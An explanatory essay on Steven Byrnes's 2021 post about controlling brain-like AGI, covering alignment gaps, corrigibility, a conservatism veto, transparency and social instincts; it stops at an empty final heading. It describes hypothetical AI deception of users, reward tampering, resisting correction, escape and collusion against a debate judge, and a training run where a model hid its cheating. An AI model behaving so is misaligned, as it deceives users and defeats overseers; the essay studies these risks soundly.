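# Steven Byrnes's "Solving the Whole AGI Control Problem, Version 0.0001"

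## The kind of AI the post assumes and the problem it sets

Steven Byrnes, a Boston physicist who had just become a full-time AI safety researcher, published the long post "Solving the Whole AGI Control Problem, Version 0.0001" on the forum LessWrong on 8 April 2021. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn, plan and solve new problems across all fields, as people can. Byrnes used "control problem" to mean making such an AI try to do what its designers intend, though other writers use it to mean containing an AI that may be hostile. He went through every approach he could think of, asked whether anyone could follow it all the way to a working solution, and ended with two that seemed to him to have the fewest gaps. One was an AGI with helpful motives and a habit of caution, and the other was an AGI with something like human social instincts.

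Byrnes earned his doctorate at Berkeley, where his research included solar cells and laser physics. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, on atomic clocks, satellites and other projects. He had blogged about AGI safety since 2019, when work and children left him time. He then received a one-year grant and told the forum that he would spend the year studying what algorithm the human brain runs and applying the answer to AGI safety. He now does the same work at Astera, a nonprofit research organisation.

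The post grew out of Byrnes's rule that he would spend at least one day a week thinking about the whole problem from end to end. At first he mostly stared at a blank screen and concluded that every idea was terrible, so he decided to write up the full range of approaches and let other people criticise them. He wrote for readers who already knew the literature and claimed no originality. He warned them to be especially wary of his judgement here, since he had put little thought into most of the parts, and invited anyone whose favourite idea he had dismissed too quickly to argue for it. The warning matters because many of his verdicts amount to "I have no story for how this would work", which is much weaker than an argument that it can't. He later added a note that his 2022 series explains most of the material better.

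### The agent in four parts

The post assumes the kind of AI that Byrnes had described two weeks earlier in *My AGI Threat Model* (March 2021). He expects people to build AGI by model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and plans using a learned model of the world. The agent has four parts. The world-model, value function and planner start out random and learn, while programmers write the reward function.

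Suppose a user asks an assistant of this kind to book her a trip to Lisbon in May. Its world-model contains what it has learned about airlines, calendars, hotels and this user. No one entered this information by hand. The algorithm learned to predict what comes next, and the world-model consists of the patterns that helped it predict. The planner proposes a thought, such as "take the cheap flight at five in the morning", and the world-model predicts that the user would save money but sleep little and complain. The value function gives this imagined outcome a low score, so the planner drops the thought and tries another, "ask whether the dates can move". That scores higher, so the assistant asks. Comparisons like this one determine everything the assistant does, including what it thinks about next.

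The reward function acts after the AI has chosen the flight and hotel. Suppose the programmers have wired it to a button that the user presses when she is satisfied with the itinerary. When she presses it, the code issues a reward, which changes the value function so that thoughts like the ones that led to the reward will score higher next time.

Byrnes assumes that the alteration follows some generalisation of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in the field. In its textbook form the agent takes the value V(s) that it had given to a situation s, and compares it with the reward r that arrived plus the value of the situation s′ that came next:

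δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V(s) goes up a little when things go better than the agent predicted (δ is positive) and down when they go worse. A board-game program would assign values to positions on the board, but Byrnes generalises this so that his agent can assign a value to any concept in its world-model, even an idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation".

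Byrnes also assumes that the three learned parts keep learning after release. If the user explains that she would like to fly into Lisbon and home from Porto, the world-model has to store that idea permanently, and the value function has to learn when it is worth considering. When a trip scores well and requires a visa, the value function must also learn to value getting the visa itself. A commenter found this continued learning implausible. In 2021 the field was moving towards training once on a huge dataset, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could apparently pick up new ideas mid-conversation with its weights fixed. Byrnes granted that many reasonable people shared the commenter's view. The dispute matters because failures that first appear after years of good performance require values or concepts that are still changing. But another reader pointed out that regularly updating and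 re-releasing a fixed model would have much the same effect, though more slowly, which seems right.

One reason to expect this design rather than another is that researchers were already building simpler relatives of it, such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. The main reason is that Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way, which is why he later called the design "brain-like AGI". If he is right, the design can certainly reach general intelligence, which nobody can say as confidently of the alternatives, and neuroscientists as well as engineers are working towards it. Byrnes thought people were trying to build such an AI and might succeed, but he was not recommending that anyone do so.

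### Two gaps between intention and motive

*My AGI Threat Model* attributes the danger to two possible mismatches. The reward function may differ from what the designers want (the outer alignment problem), and the learned value function may differ from what the rewards would support (the inner alignment problem).

The outer gap opens because a reward function is code, and designers can write code that detects a button press but not code that detects whether the user is glad she took this trip. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that someone optimises hard stops tracking what they wanted to measure. A weak assistant can get the button pressed only by finding decent flights. A much more capable one might hide the hotel's bad reviews or press the button itself. Designers can try to patch the code with human feedback, but feedback is expensive to collect, and people cannot always judge whether the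 agent did the right thing, let alone whether it did so for the right reason. Designers will also reward things they do not value in themselves. Byrnes's main example is curiosity. An agent may need a drive for novelty to learn at all, but no one can say what that drive will turn into in a very capable agent. He imagines an agent that loves inventing and solving ever harder mathematics problems and uses up the universe's resources doing so.

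Language models have made this worry look dated to some people, because a chatbot asked to remove a program's memory leaks will not usually delete the program. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the announcement of a revised edition of the 2022 series, Byrnes replies that such models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, and that their common sense about instructions comes from the same place. An agent that works out its own solutions from reward lacks that source. He argues that no principled line separates a clever solution the agent's designers hadn't thought of from a loophole they hadn't thought of, so designers who build an agent to find the first will also get the second. His reply loses some force for language models as developers train them more heavily on reward, since it depends on their abilities coming overwhelmingly from imitation, but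 it still holds for the kind of agent he has in mind.

Byrnes first argued for the inner gap by saying that the value function must differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. Programmers can give the reward function any input, from a button to a camera, while the value function takes only concepts in the world-model. A person who has the concept of football can like it, but she cannot like a pattern she has never conceived of, even if she would find it rewarding once she met it. She can also dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no inborn reward circuit could evaluate. The commenter who had questioned online learning objected that nobody wants the two functions to be equal, because the value function should match the expected sum of future rewards. For example, an agent rewarded for being high up gets a high reward at the top of a slide, but the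 value there is low because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless and said he would change the text. His conclusion still holds, because a learned estimate of that sum can be badly wrong, especially in situations new to the agent.

One way it can go wrong is that the history of rewards fits more than one motive. Every press of the trip assistant's button is consistent with the assistant valuing a pleased user or valuing the press itself. Similarly, if you punish an agent whenever you catch it lying, it may learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. Both motives fit all the training data, but they lead to different behavior once the agent could get away with a lie.

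The algorithm can also make errors in credit assignment, the step in which it guesses what caused a reward and raises the value of that thing. Byrnes borrows a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found true love, and turned out to be coming down with flu. Similarly, if the user presses the button because a promotion has put her in a good mood, the assistant may develop a lasting preference for whichever airline it had booked. That mistake is fairly harmless, but the agent has no independent motive to correct such mistakes, because its motives come from credit assignment.

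An AI's motives can also conflict, and it may act on one in a way that stops it from acting on another later. Byrnes gives the example of liking both candy and being healthy, and throwing out all his candy when he isn't hungry. Similarly, an assistant that values both thrift and comfort might, when thrift is the stronger motive, buy the user a year of non-refundable economy tickets. Designers who wrote a reward function to produce a balance of motives could find that one had shut out the others, and they might be unable to predict which.

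The most unsettling shifts are in the concepts that define the agent's goals. "Do what the user wants" is a clear goal as long as the world-model represents the user as a single mind with settled wishes. Once the agent learns that people hold contradictory wishes, which change with the context, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has served faithfully for seven years, reads a philosophy book, converts to panpsychism (the view that mind is present in all matter), and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. If that can happen, the owners can infer less from a long record of good behaviour than they would hope.

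Further training may also fail to correct the agent. People often manipulate their own future rewards, for instance by leaving their phone across the room so they won't check Facebook. An agent that understands how rewards change its values has reason to interfere with its rewards too, so that it keeps its current goals.

Byrnes uses instrumental convergence to explain how faulty motives could lead to catastrophe. This is the argument that very different goals all give an agent reason to avoid shutdown, gain resources and copy itself. For example, a programmer who wants climate change solved might build an AGI to want whatever the programmer wants. A small error in training could leave it wanting climate change solved for its own sake, which would make the programmer a possible obstacle. Byrnes also holds that many groups can build such systems, that no one can deter them by proving the project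 hopeless, that the only real test of a safety method is to run it, and that no safer design is ready. He therefore expects worsening accidents over some number of years, ending in one that humanity cannot reverse, even if somebody has meanwhile built a well-behaved AGI. One reader doubted that these accidents would happen, arguing that early systems would be too weak to cause serious ones and later systems would be clever enough to wait. When another reader sketched a similar story, in which an AI escapes and bides its time, Byrnes answered that it was grimmer than his own but that the same research was needed.

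Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, posted a draft summary in the comments and published it on 2 April in his Alignment Newsletter. He described the same two gaps and used the corrected definition of the inner one, as a failure of the value function to represent expected long-term reward. He disagreed with some details but thought the threat model was worth thinking about, mainly because it was fairly concrete about what AGI would look like and included a plausible story of how people would build it and how it would cause trouble. He added that the story's plausibility still needed work, since a change in the story could change which research was worth doing. He did not give a probability for the threat model.

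Byrnes doubted that dividing the problem into outer and inner alignment helps in finding a solution. The ideas he thought most promising aimed to align the value function directly with the human's intention, which would close both gaps at once.

### A world-model without labels

Closing both gaps by editing the agent directly, setting the value of its concept of honesty to "good", would be hard because the concept would be difficult to find. In the April post, Byrnes illustrates this by imagining himself at a terminal, attempting a similar edit. The world-model consists of millions of entries recording, for example, that when pattern 98,739 occurs, pattern 24,567,982 tends to follow. The value function assigns numbers to those patterns, and each number applies only in the context of some other pattern. None of the patterns has a name, and there is no index in which to look up "honesty".

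A programmer can try to find the entry for deception indirectly, by showing the AGI related material and seeing which entries become active. The word "deception" activates a few thousand entries, some of which probably have to do with nouns or the shapes of letters. A video of Alice deceiving Bob activates tens of thousands. The entries that appear in both sets might be the AGI's concept of deception, or something that merely accompanied it both times. Byrnes had no strong argument that such tinkering would work or that it would fail, and he was bothered most by not seeing how anyone could tell.

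The difficulty arises because the agent learns from scratch. When the programmers write the reward function, the agent does not yet have a concept of honesty, so their code cannot refer to it. Once the agent has learned it, the concept is one unlabeled pattern among millions. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* Byrnes allows that people might, with enough time, understand any given pattern, though he has doubts even about that, since a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned habits that nobody could easily put into words. But there would be millions of patterns to understand, the agent would keep changing them as it learned, and a company that kept stopping its AGI to inspect it would fall behind a competitor that did not.

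Nearly every approach in the 2021 post runs into this obstacle at some point, and Byrnes's verdicts apply only to agents that have it. He says repeatedly that he is assuming this type of AGI, so an approach he sets aside might still suit another design. The post also covers only control, which Byrnes considers one part of "safe and beneficial AGI". He calls the other parts hard and necessary but admits that he has nothing intelligent to say about them. One of these, getting people to adopt a control method, follows from his own threat model. If many groups can build such an agent, the method helps only where people use it, and they would have to use it even when it made the agent slower or less capable. Byrnes hopes that researchers in AI strategy and governance will find a way for the builders to coordinate.

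## The first path in the 2021 post, a helpful and cautious AGI

The more direct of Byrnes's two paths is to make the AGI want to help its supervisor and to add a rule that stops it from acting when its motives conflict. This desire to help is usually called corrigibility. Byrnes uses the term in AI researcher Paul Christiano's broad sense, in which a corrigible system tries to do what its supervisor wants it to try to do.

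Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that this motive might not survive in an arbitrarily powerful AGI that can examine and rewrite itself. Byrnes thinks that standard is too high, and he knows of nobody with a serious prospect of meeting it. He relies on Christiano's view that a solution needs to last only until all present thinking about AI is obsolete. A corrigible AGI of moderate power could help people work out what comes next, or accept a better goal once they found one.

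### Three reasons to be helpful

Some people want to be helpful, so a brain-like AGI should be able to want that too. Byrnes distinguishes three possible motives for wanting to be helpful.

One possible motive is the desire for praise. A person with this motive enjoys imagining being thanked for helping, and dislikes the idea of deceiving someone because he might get caught and make people angry. This is the easiest motive to install. Programmers who wire a reward button into the AGI would probably instill much of it without trying. But it restrains the AGI only when the AGI might get caught, so the AGI would accept a deception good enough to escape notice. Supervisors could improve on this if they could see the AGI's reasons and reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason. Byrnes did not know how to let them see those reasons, so he stopped thinking about approval as a training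 signal.

Something similar has happened with a language model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. A language model differs from the agent Byrnes assumes, and these results don't show that it wanted praise. The parallel is only that training against visible misconduct can make misconduct less visible without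 making it rarer.

Byrnes considers empathy a better motive than the desire for praise, but still not good enough. An empathetic person loves to see a friend succeed and hates to imagine him hurt by a lie. An AGI with this motive would have no objection to a lie that left someone happier. If the trip assistant predicted that the user would enjoy a different hotel more and never find out about the lie, it might tell her that her chosen hotel was full. Byrnes grants that the boundary of manipulation is blurry, but this AGI wouldn't even be trying to avoid manipulation.

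Byrnes has no reliable way to install empathy either. Programmers might start with human-like social emotions, in which the agent automatically simulates other people's feelings. But people can avoid that simulation by reasoning about others as they would about any object, and an AGI could presumably do the same.

Byrnes prefers the motive of a person who helps because she likes being helpful and likes thinking of herself as a helpful person. Manipulating someone would bother her even if nobody found out and that person ended up better off. To give an AGI this motive, programmers could show it videos or descriptions of conduct labeled right or wrong. Or they could find the concepts it connects with the words "helpful" and "manipulative" and mark the first as good and the second as bad. Byrnes thinks the two methods are more similar than they look, since people learn much of what those words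 mean from examples.

Motives based on praise or happiness fail because an AGI can obtain either by deceit. A motive based on the concept of helpfulness avoids this weakness, but it depends entirely on how the AGI applies the concept to new situations and whether it applies the concept to itself.

### From other people's conduct to its own

The programmers want the AGI to dislike the thought "I am manipulating Bob". But labelled videos show other people, so if the programmers mark a video of Alice manipulating Bob as bad, the AGI may instead come to dislike seeing Alice manipulate Bob. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem, and in 2021 he was stuck on it.

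In his 2022 series, Byrnes distinguishes an AGI that dislikes being deceptive from one that dislikes people being deceptive. He would congratulate the owner of the first, but tell the owner of the second to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone. The first can avoid being deceptive simply by telling the truth, while the second has a reason to stop billions of people from lying, and the surest ways to do that are to control them or get rid of them. It might even lie to its owners if one lie would prevent millions of others.

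Byrnes wants early AGIs to treat a harm they caused as much worse than a harm they had nothing to do with, because he wants them to be careful and to do nothing when in doubt. He has some sympathy with the objection that caring about who did something is a human vice that nobody should copy into a machine, since the same habit of mind leads people to jockey for credit and dodge blame. Another worry is that the AGI would build a second machine to do the harm. Byrnes thinks the human version of the preference is fairly robust to this. If he built a robot that robbed a bank and then blamed the robot, he says, he would fool nobody, including himself.

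Programmers could avoid the first-person problem by labelling the AGI's own actions. But the AGI would then have to act before it had learned how to behave, and the labels would not distinguish being dishonest from getting caught, which was also the problem with praise. Byrnes suggests two other approaches. Programmers might find out how the world-model represents the AGI itself, and use this to convert a judgement about Alice into one about the AGI. Or they might study how people make this kind of conversion. Someone who notices that all her friends are wearing green lipstick may start wanting to wear it too, so human social instincts can evidently turn an observation about others into a wish about oneself.

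A reader of the 2022 series pointed out that programmers can test an AGI during training and modify it as they go, an advantage over evolution, which couldn't pause a four-year-old and inspect his brain. But programmers can only use this advantage well if they understand what they are looking at, which is hard because the AGI's world-model has no labels.

### Refusing plans on which the motives conflict

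Even if the programmers solved the first-person problem, Byrnes expects the AGI's motives to be somewhat incoherent and to conflict in unusual cases. He therefore proposes "conservatism", in which the AGI rejects any plan on which its motives conflict. His example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Byrnes wants the AGI to dislike both options and keep looking for a way to stop the train and save everyone. If it finds none, it either does nothing, which the programmers have coded as always acceptable, or shuts down temporarily and asks a person for guidance.

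As an invented example, suppose the trip assistant scores every plan from −10 to +10 on thrift, comfort and honesty. A veto rejects any plan that scores below zero on any one of the three, even if its total is positive.

| Plan | Thrift | Comfort | Honesty | Sum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a funeral to get a bereavement fare | +9 | +6 | −7 | +8 | Rejected |
| Buy an ordinary fare with one stop | +3 | +2 | +1 | +6 | Allowed |
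| Buy a cheap flight at dawn | +5 | −2 | +1 | +4 | Rejected |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always allowed |

An assistant that picks the plan with the highest sum invents the funeral, because the savings and the better seat outweigh the lie. With the veto, it buys the ordinary fare. But the veto also rules out the dawn flight, which some users would happily take. If the programmers relax the limit to −3, the dawn flight is allowed but the lie is still blocked. If they relax it to −8, the lie is allowed too, and the assistant chooses it because it again has the highest sum.

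Byrnes also hopes that conservatism will keep one motive from undermining another. For instance, the trip assistant's preference for comfort would stop it from buying a year of non-refundable economy tickets. He admits to hanging "an awful lot of hope" on the idea, because it would solve several problems he has no other answer to.

The veto stops a bad plan only if the plan scores badly on at least one motive. Byrnes points out that if every motive goes wrong in some unusual cases, an AGI with fifty motives might find a plan on which all fifty go wrong together. For example, the assistant's idea of honesty might cover what it tells its user but not what it types into an airline's form. The invented funeral would then score perhaps +1 for honesty and pass.

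Byrnes was optimistic for two reasons. An AGI with brain-like algorithms may end up with human-like concepts, and it would plan to kill everyone only if it grossly misunderstood what people find acceptable. The first reason seems stronger, because an agent that searches through enormous numbers of plans will tend to find the rare ones on which its errors coincide. How rare those plans are therefore matters a great deal.

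Nobody knew how to estimate that. Gordon Worley, commenting on the post, held that Goodhart's law takes effect under even the weakest optimisation, at least for a system that must never go wrong. He read Christiano as thinking that the problem is milder and that people could correct a system well before disaster. Worley had seen no formal argument that a given amount of optimisation, under given conditions, produces a given chance of failure. Without one, he said, people can only disagree over what feels safe. The programmers who set the assistant's limit at −3 or −8 would also have to rely on what feels safe.

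Another commenter objected to treating inaction as special. The commenter argued that the controller of a moving vehicle has to make a decision many times a second, every available path carries some risk, and doing nothing is also a decision. A well-engineered system should therefore choose the path with the least expected harm. Byrnes replied that this approach is sound for a self-driving car but very dangerous for an AGI. If the programmers defined harm as death or injury, the AGI would have a reason to lock everybody in underground bunkers with padded walls. If their code miscalculated expected harm in some odd case, the AGI might find that case and do something worse.

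Byrnes would not put a conservative AGI in charge of a train, since much simpler systems were already driving trains in the 1960s. An electric grid is a harder case, because stopping a blackout may take both inventive thinking and a split-second decision. He would leave people in charge of the grid until the first AGIs had helped them design something better. The commenter objected that the main thing people need AGI for is to keep them alive, and that an AGI doing this will constantly face decisions in which every option harms someone.

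Byrnes defends inaction mainly by arguing that an AGI cannot cause an irreversible global catastrophe by doing nothing. That seems right, but his threat model includes many groups building AGIs, and a cautious AGI that does nothing offers no protection against another group's reckless one.

The 2022 series adds that an AGI paralysed by caution would not stay that way, because its programmers would turn down the caution until it did something useful. The caution that remained might be too little to keep anyone safe. Conservatism thus gives the AGI a dial that trades capability for safety. Byrnes thinks such dials are unavoidable. Any AGI becomes faster, more powerful and less safe if its owners stop pausing to study it, let it carry out plans they don't understand, and give it unrestricted internet access.

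Byrnes takes some comfort from people wanting their AGI to stay under control, though he doubts that this is enough when they are competing. One alternative to coordination is for a single careful team to get far ahead and use its AGI to stop the others. He considers this much worse than coordination but still better than extinction. He also doesn't think every dial that trades ability for safety is acceptable. If a little safety required giving up nearly all of the AGI's abilities, the method would be useless in practice, and he did not know whether conservatism was like that.

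### Whether a helpful AGI stays helpful

Byrnes relies on conservatism partly because he doubts that an AGI that wants to help will correct flaws in that motive on its own. Christiano argued in a 2017 essay, "Corrigibility", that it might. A roughly helpful AGI would notice that its supervisor disliked some of its preferences and would want to change them, which would make it more helpful. He called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many imperfect starting motives would develop into a helpful one, so programmers wouldn't have to get the motive exactly right.

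Byrnes objects that the correction depends on some of the preferences that might drift, including the AGI's idea of what it means for a person to want something, its sense of how people normally communicate, and its inclination to monitor itself. The last seems the most worrying, because an AGI that checks itself slightly less is also slightly less likely to notice the change, so the error could grow.

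Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, for a different reason. He expects powerful AGIs to care about how the future turns out, and an agent that cares only about this has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected agent would aim at a different future. Byrnes answered in 2021 that an agent can care about other things as well as outcomes. It might want to slow global warming and also want to be helpful to its supervisor while doing so. Caring about the outcome would make it capable, and caring about being helpful would make it accept correction. Byrnes thinks such a mixture could survive the agent's own reflection, so he rejects Yudkowsky's argument as well as Christiano's. He said he was uncertain but leaning pessimistic about whether a preference for helpfulness would develop safely without outside checks.

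The answer affects who should decide when the AGI needs advice. A helpful person doesn't need an alarm to tell her to ask when she is unsure, and an AGI that wanted to ask could use its full intelligence to recognise doubtful cases. But the desire to ask can also go wrong in new situations. For example, the supervisor may be drunk, confused or dead, or the AGI may ask a leading question. A veto that the programmers build in separately does not depend on the AGI wanting to be careful.

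Byrnes only sketched other ways to keep the AGI's goals stable. Programmers might build a meter for correct goals and forbid changes that worsen the reading, or they might keep old copies of the AGI that can veto important decisions. Nobody knows how to build the meter, and an old copy might not understand new plans because it would have to judge them with old concepts.

### Seeing what the agent is trying to do

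An AGI will presumably be able to tell the truth or lie about what it is trying to do. Byrnes wanted enough transparency to tell the difference. He found it hard to imagine success without this, except perhaps through human-like social instincts, but he couldn't see how any transparency proposal would lead to even a vague working solution.

His most concrete idea is to keep track of where the agent's values come from. A person who throws away a candy wrapper can't tell whether the habit ultimately goes back to other people's approval or to a liking for tidy places. Programmers could build an AGI that keeps such a record. They would divide the reward r into components, such as r₁ for following yesterday's command and r₂ for following last week's, and give each component its own value function. Each value function learns by the temporal-difference rule, using only its own reward:

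Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the programmers add up these updates for all the components, the separate rewards add up to r and the separate values add up to V:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is the ordinary rule for a single value function, so if the components add up to the total at the start, they still do after every update. Suppose all the values start at zero, α is 0.1, and an action earns +3 for yesterday's command and −1 for last week's. V₁ rises by 0.3, V₂ falls by 0.1, and the total rises by 0.2, as it would for a single reward of +2. The match requires that the components use the same α and γ and learn from the same experiences, and that the agent choose its actions by the total. In a neural network the match may be only approximate, because changing the network for one situation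 also changes its estimates for others.

Commenters told Byrnes that people were already building systems like this and that they worked as he had imagined. Programmers could then say that an action was mostly due to one stream of reward, but Byrnes did not know what they should do next. The record also identifies only the reward, not what the agent came to value as a result. It would not distinguish an assistant that wants the user to be pleased from one that wants the button pressed, because both motives would be traced to the same button.

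To tell those two apart, the programmers would have to look inside the world-model. They might find the AGI's concept of deception by comparing the entries that different examples of deception activate, but this would not show whether the AGI was planning to deceive anyone. Byrnes wondered whether interpretability tools could distinguish "I will do X" from "Bob is doing X" even when nobody knew what X was, which might help with the first-person problem. He had no strong reason to think this was possible, and put the question on his to-do list.

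Perhaps other AGIs could read the AGI's thoughts if people can't. Byrnes considered a tower in which each AGI examines the thinking of a slightly more capable one above it and sends it rewards, or a pyramid in which several weaker AGIs supervise a stronger one. The AGIs at every level would still have to read a world-model, which is difficult, and he didn't want to assume that they would figure out how. People's intentions might also get garbled on the way up, as in a game of telephone. The lowest AGI would also need a trustworthy supervisor. Using human approval would bring back the praise motive. An AGI that faithfully imitated a trustworthy person might work, but Byrnes thought that anyone who could build one would have better and simpler uses for it.

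## The second path, human-like social instincts, and the approaches set aside

Byrnes's second path is to build into the AGI something like the instincts behind compassion, guilt and norm-following in people. He wants its moral judgements to match human ones even in new situations. Suppose a company wants to delete a running copy of a person's mind to free up computer memory. Past judgements don't settle whether this is acceptable, because they fit many different rules. The rule an agent arrives at depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its learning algorithm to extend a pattern in one way rather than another. Byrnes thinks an AGI will extend moral patterns as people do only if it runs similar algorithms. He therefore proposes that researchers learn how the brain produces social instincts, write similar algorithms into the AGI, and turn off jealousy and any other instincts they don't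 want.

In a later exchange, a reader replied that the AGI would not need human drives, only a good enough model of human reasoning to work out how much people would value the copied mind. But an agent can predict what people value without caring about it. The designers would still have to make the AGI want to act on its prediction, and that prediction would be one more unlabelled pattern in its world-model.

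*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a different doubt. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they may be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training. AIs with alien motives might also be reliable enough. Even so, the essay describes relying on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power as extremely dangerous.

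Social instincts might also help with the first-person problem. When Byrnes published an update on his research plans in August 2021, a reader suggested that if an AGI disapproved of Alice's deceptions and saw that it resembled Alice, it would disapprove of its own deceptions too. Byrnes answered that understanding someone's position is different from adopting their goals. He can think it good for spiders to eat flies, and imagine being a spider, without wanting to eat a fly. He expected an AGI to apply its judgement of Alice to itself only if its designers had given it human-like social instincts.

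### Imitating a person

Designers might hope to get human judgement without understanding how it works, by training the AGI to imitate a trustworthy person. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a simple setup in which a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer see videos and other material, and a model learns to predict what they type. The resulting imitators could think much faster than people, and there could be a great many of them.

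One reader of that proposal objected that dangerous AGI would probably arrive first. A safe imitation has to reproduce a person in detail, including quirks that don't matter, while an ordinary AGI models people only as closely as its task requires. A defender replied that an AGI trying to take over the world would also need a good model of human strategic reasoning. That narrows the difference in difficulty, but only the imitation has to get human values right as well.

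Another reader worried that a neural network might learn to plan before it learned how limited human planning is, and so temporarily become a powerful planner with the wrong goals. The defender answered that a good predictor would quickly rule out the idea that humans are such powerful planners, since the people in the house never try to take over the world. The reader called this a very good argument but doubted that neural networks learn in such an orderly way.

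Byrnes was more concerned with what an imitator does in situations unlike its training. It has to reach the same conclusions as the person it imitates, for the same reasons, or it will stop imitating her just when designers need it to think about something new. He doubted that training would find the human way of generalising unless the design was already brain-like, even though almost any general-purpose algorithm can in theory emulate any other. He believed that social instincts are at the core of morality, so he thought the designers would have to write a rough version of those instincts into the code and let imitation adjust the settings they weren't sure about.

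By then, researchers would have done most of the work needed for the second path. Byrnes asks why they should copy a particular person, including that person's jealousy, when they could make the instincts as friendly as possible and let the AGI learn. He keeps imitation as a fallback for adjusting settings that nobody can work out directly.

A good imitation could also become more capable than the original, because it would keep learning as though the person had far more time to read and think. Byrnes was reasonably confident that designers could enlarge its working memory, at least somewhat, without corrupting its knowledge or motives.

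### What could go wrong with the instincts

Byrnes was slightly worried that nobody would work out the social instincts, and much more worried that nobody could confirm the solution before an AGI existed to test it on. His partial answer is that the right algorithm for these instincts has to fit many findings from psychology and neuroscience, and that scientists can run new experiments once they have specific ideas to test. This evidence would rule out many wrong algorithms, but two algorithms could fit everything known about people and still behave differently in a mind unlike any person's.

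Even the right algorithms would not be enough, because the brain also learns. An AGI with a person's instincts but a different upbringing could end up with different values. In the worst case, the instincts develop properly only in a human body that grows up in a human community. Byrnes thought this unlikely but admitted it was only a hunch. If he is wrong, imitation might make up for not growing up as a human.

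The instincts might also be so entangled with pain, fear of heights and thousands of other reactions that nobody could separate them. Byrnes was optimistic that they form a fairly distinct part of the brain's design. His plan to turn off jealousy without disturbing compassion also depends on the instincts being separable.

The hardest objection to answer is that perfectly human instincts might have terrible results in a mind far more intelligent than ours. Byrnes notes that very intelligent people don't seem to lose their moral intuitions in ways the rest of us reject, though he grants that a mind a thousand times more intelligent might be different. He adds that human morality has always changed, and that people broadly endorse this even though their ancestors would not have endorsed the result, so perhaps it wouldn't be so bad if AGIs continued the process. This argument is less reassuring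 than it seems, because people judge past moral change by the standards they acquired through it. An AGI that had gradually stopped caring about humans could approve of that change for the same reason. Byrnes would also use conservatism to slow the drift in an AGI's values.

Byrnes went back and forth on the approach but felt fairly good about it overall. Working out the instincts later became his main research project, as he reports in *My AGI safety research*. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers at length how an AGI could use something like these instincts.

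Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, commented on Twitter that this path had the best odds of success. He considered AGIs devoted to compassion and unconditional love a version of it. But he thought a loving AGI would also need a reasonable amount of corrigibility in its architecture, much of it independent of what the AGI ultimately cares about. If he is right, designers who choose this path still have to solve some of the same problems as those who choose the other.

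Byrnes also sees a "consolation prize" in this path. If humanity doesn't survive, he would still want the AGIs that remain to be conscious and to live rich lives without suffering. He would like them to have some trace of love and friendship too, though he isn't sure this matters. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* similarly suggests that people who fail to keep AI under human control might still influence what it is like, including how it would treat any alien life it met. The essay's author guesses that this matters less than keeping control, but says the guess has often changed.

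To gain this benefit, designers would have to know which machines are conscious. Byrnes suggests tracing the events in the brain that lead people to say they are conscious. When someone truthfully says she is wearing a watch, the watch is one of the causes of her statement. Likewise, an explanation of why people say they are conscious should lead to consciousness itself. He thought he understood why people say this pretty well, but he was still confused about how to get from that explanation to consciousness, and in April he had put the subject low on his to-do list.

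### Debate and amplification

In AI debate, two AGIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge rewards the winner. Supporters hope that a person can spot the better argument even when she couldn't have produced it. Byrnes expects the reward to create an AGI that wants to win by any means, including hacking its opponent or the judge.

Byrnes gives three reasons to doubt the natural defence, that two equally capable opponents will keep each other in check. First, his AGIs keep learning, so one could think of a plan that takes the other by surprise. Second, attackers have usually had the advantage over defenders in computer security. Third, the two AGIs might not really be opponents. If training has made each want the signal for a win, they can work together to hack the judge and both receive it. The third reason seems the strongest, because it would apply even if the two were perfectly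 matched.

Amplification is an attempt to build a more intelligent system from safe parts. A person, or a model imitating a person, splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to assistants who may split them further, and combines the answers. This relies on factored cognition, the idea that many workers can solve a large problem even if each sees only a small piece.

Byrnes's objection comes from his years as a physicist on engineering teams. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. He sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person at each of these jobs, but the best answer to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and nobody notices this unless one person understands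 both subjects. If a hundred people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time, he says, the project would collapse. No summary of one part contains everything that the people working on another part will need.

As Byrnes understands it, even the keenest supporters of factored cognition claim only that it might work and is worth trying, and he can't disagree with that. The discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* also contains a partial answer to his objection. Imitators could organise themselves like a company, changing who does which task and who talks to whom, instead of passing questions down a fixed tree. This would repair some bad divisions of labour. But someone would still have to understand the whole problem to redraw the divisions well, and factored cognition was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

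### Limiting what the AGI can do

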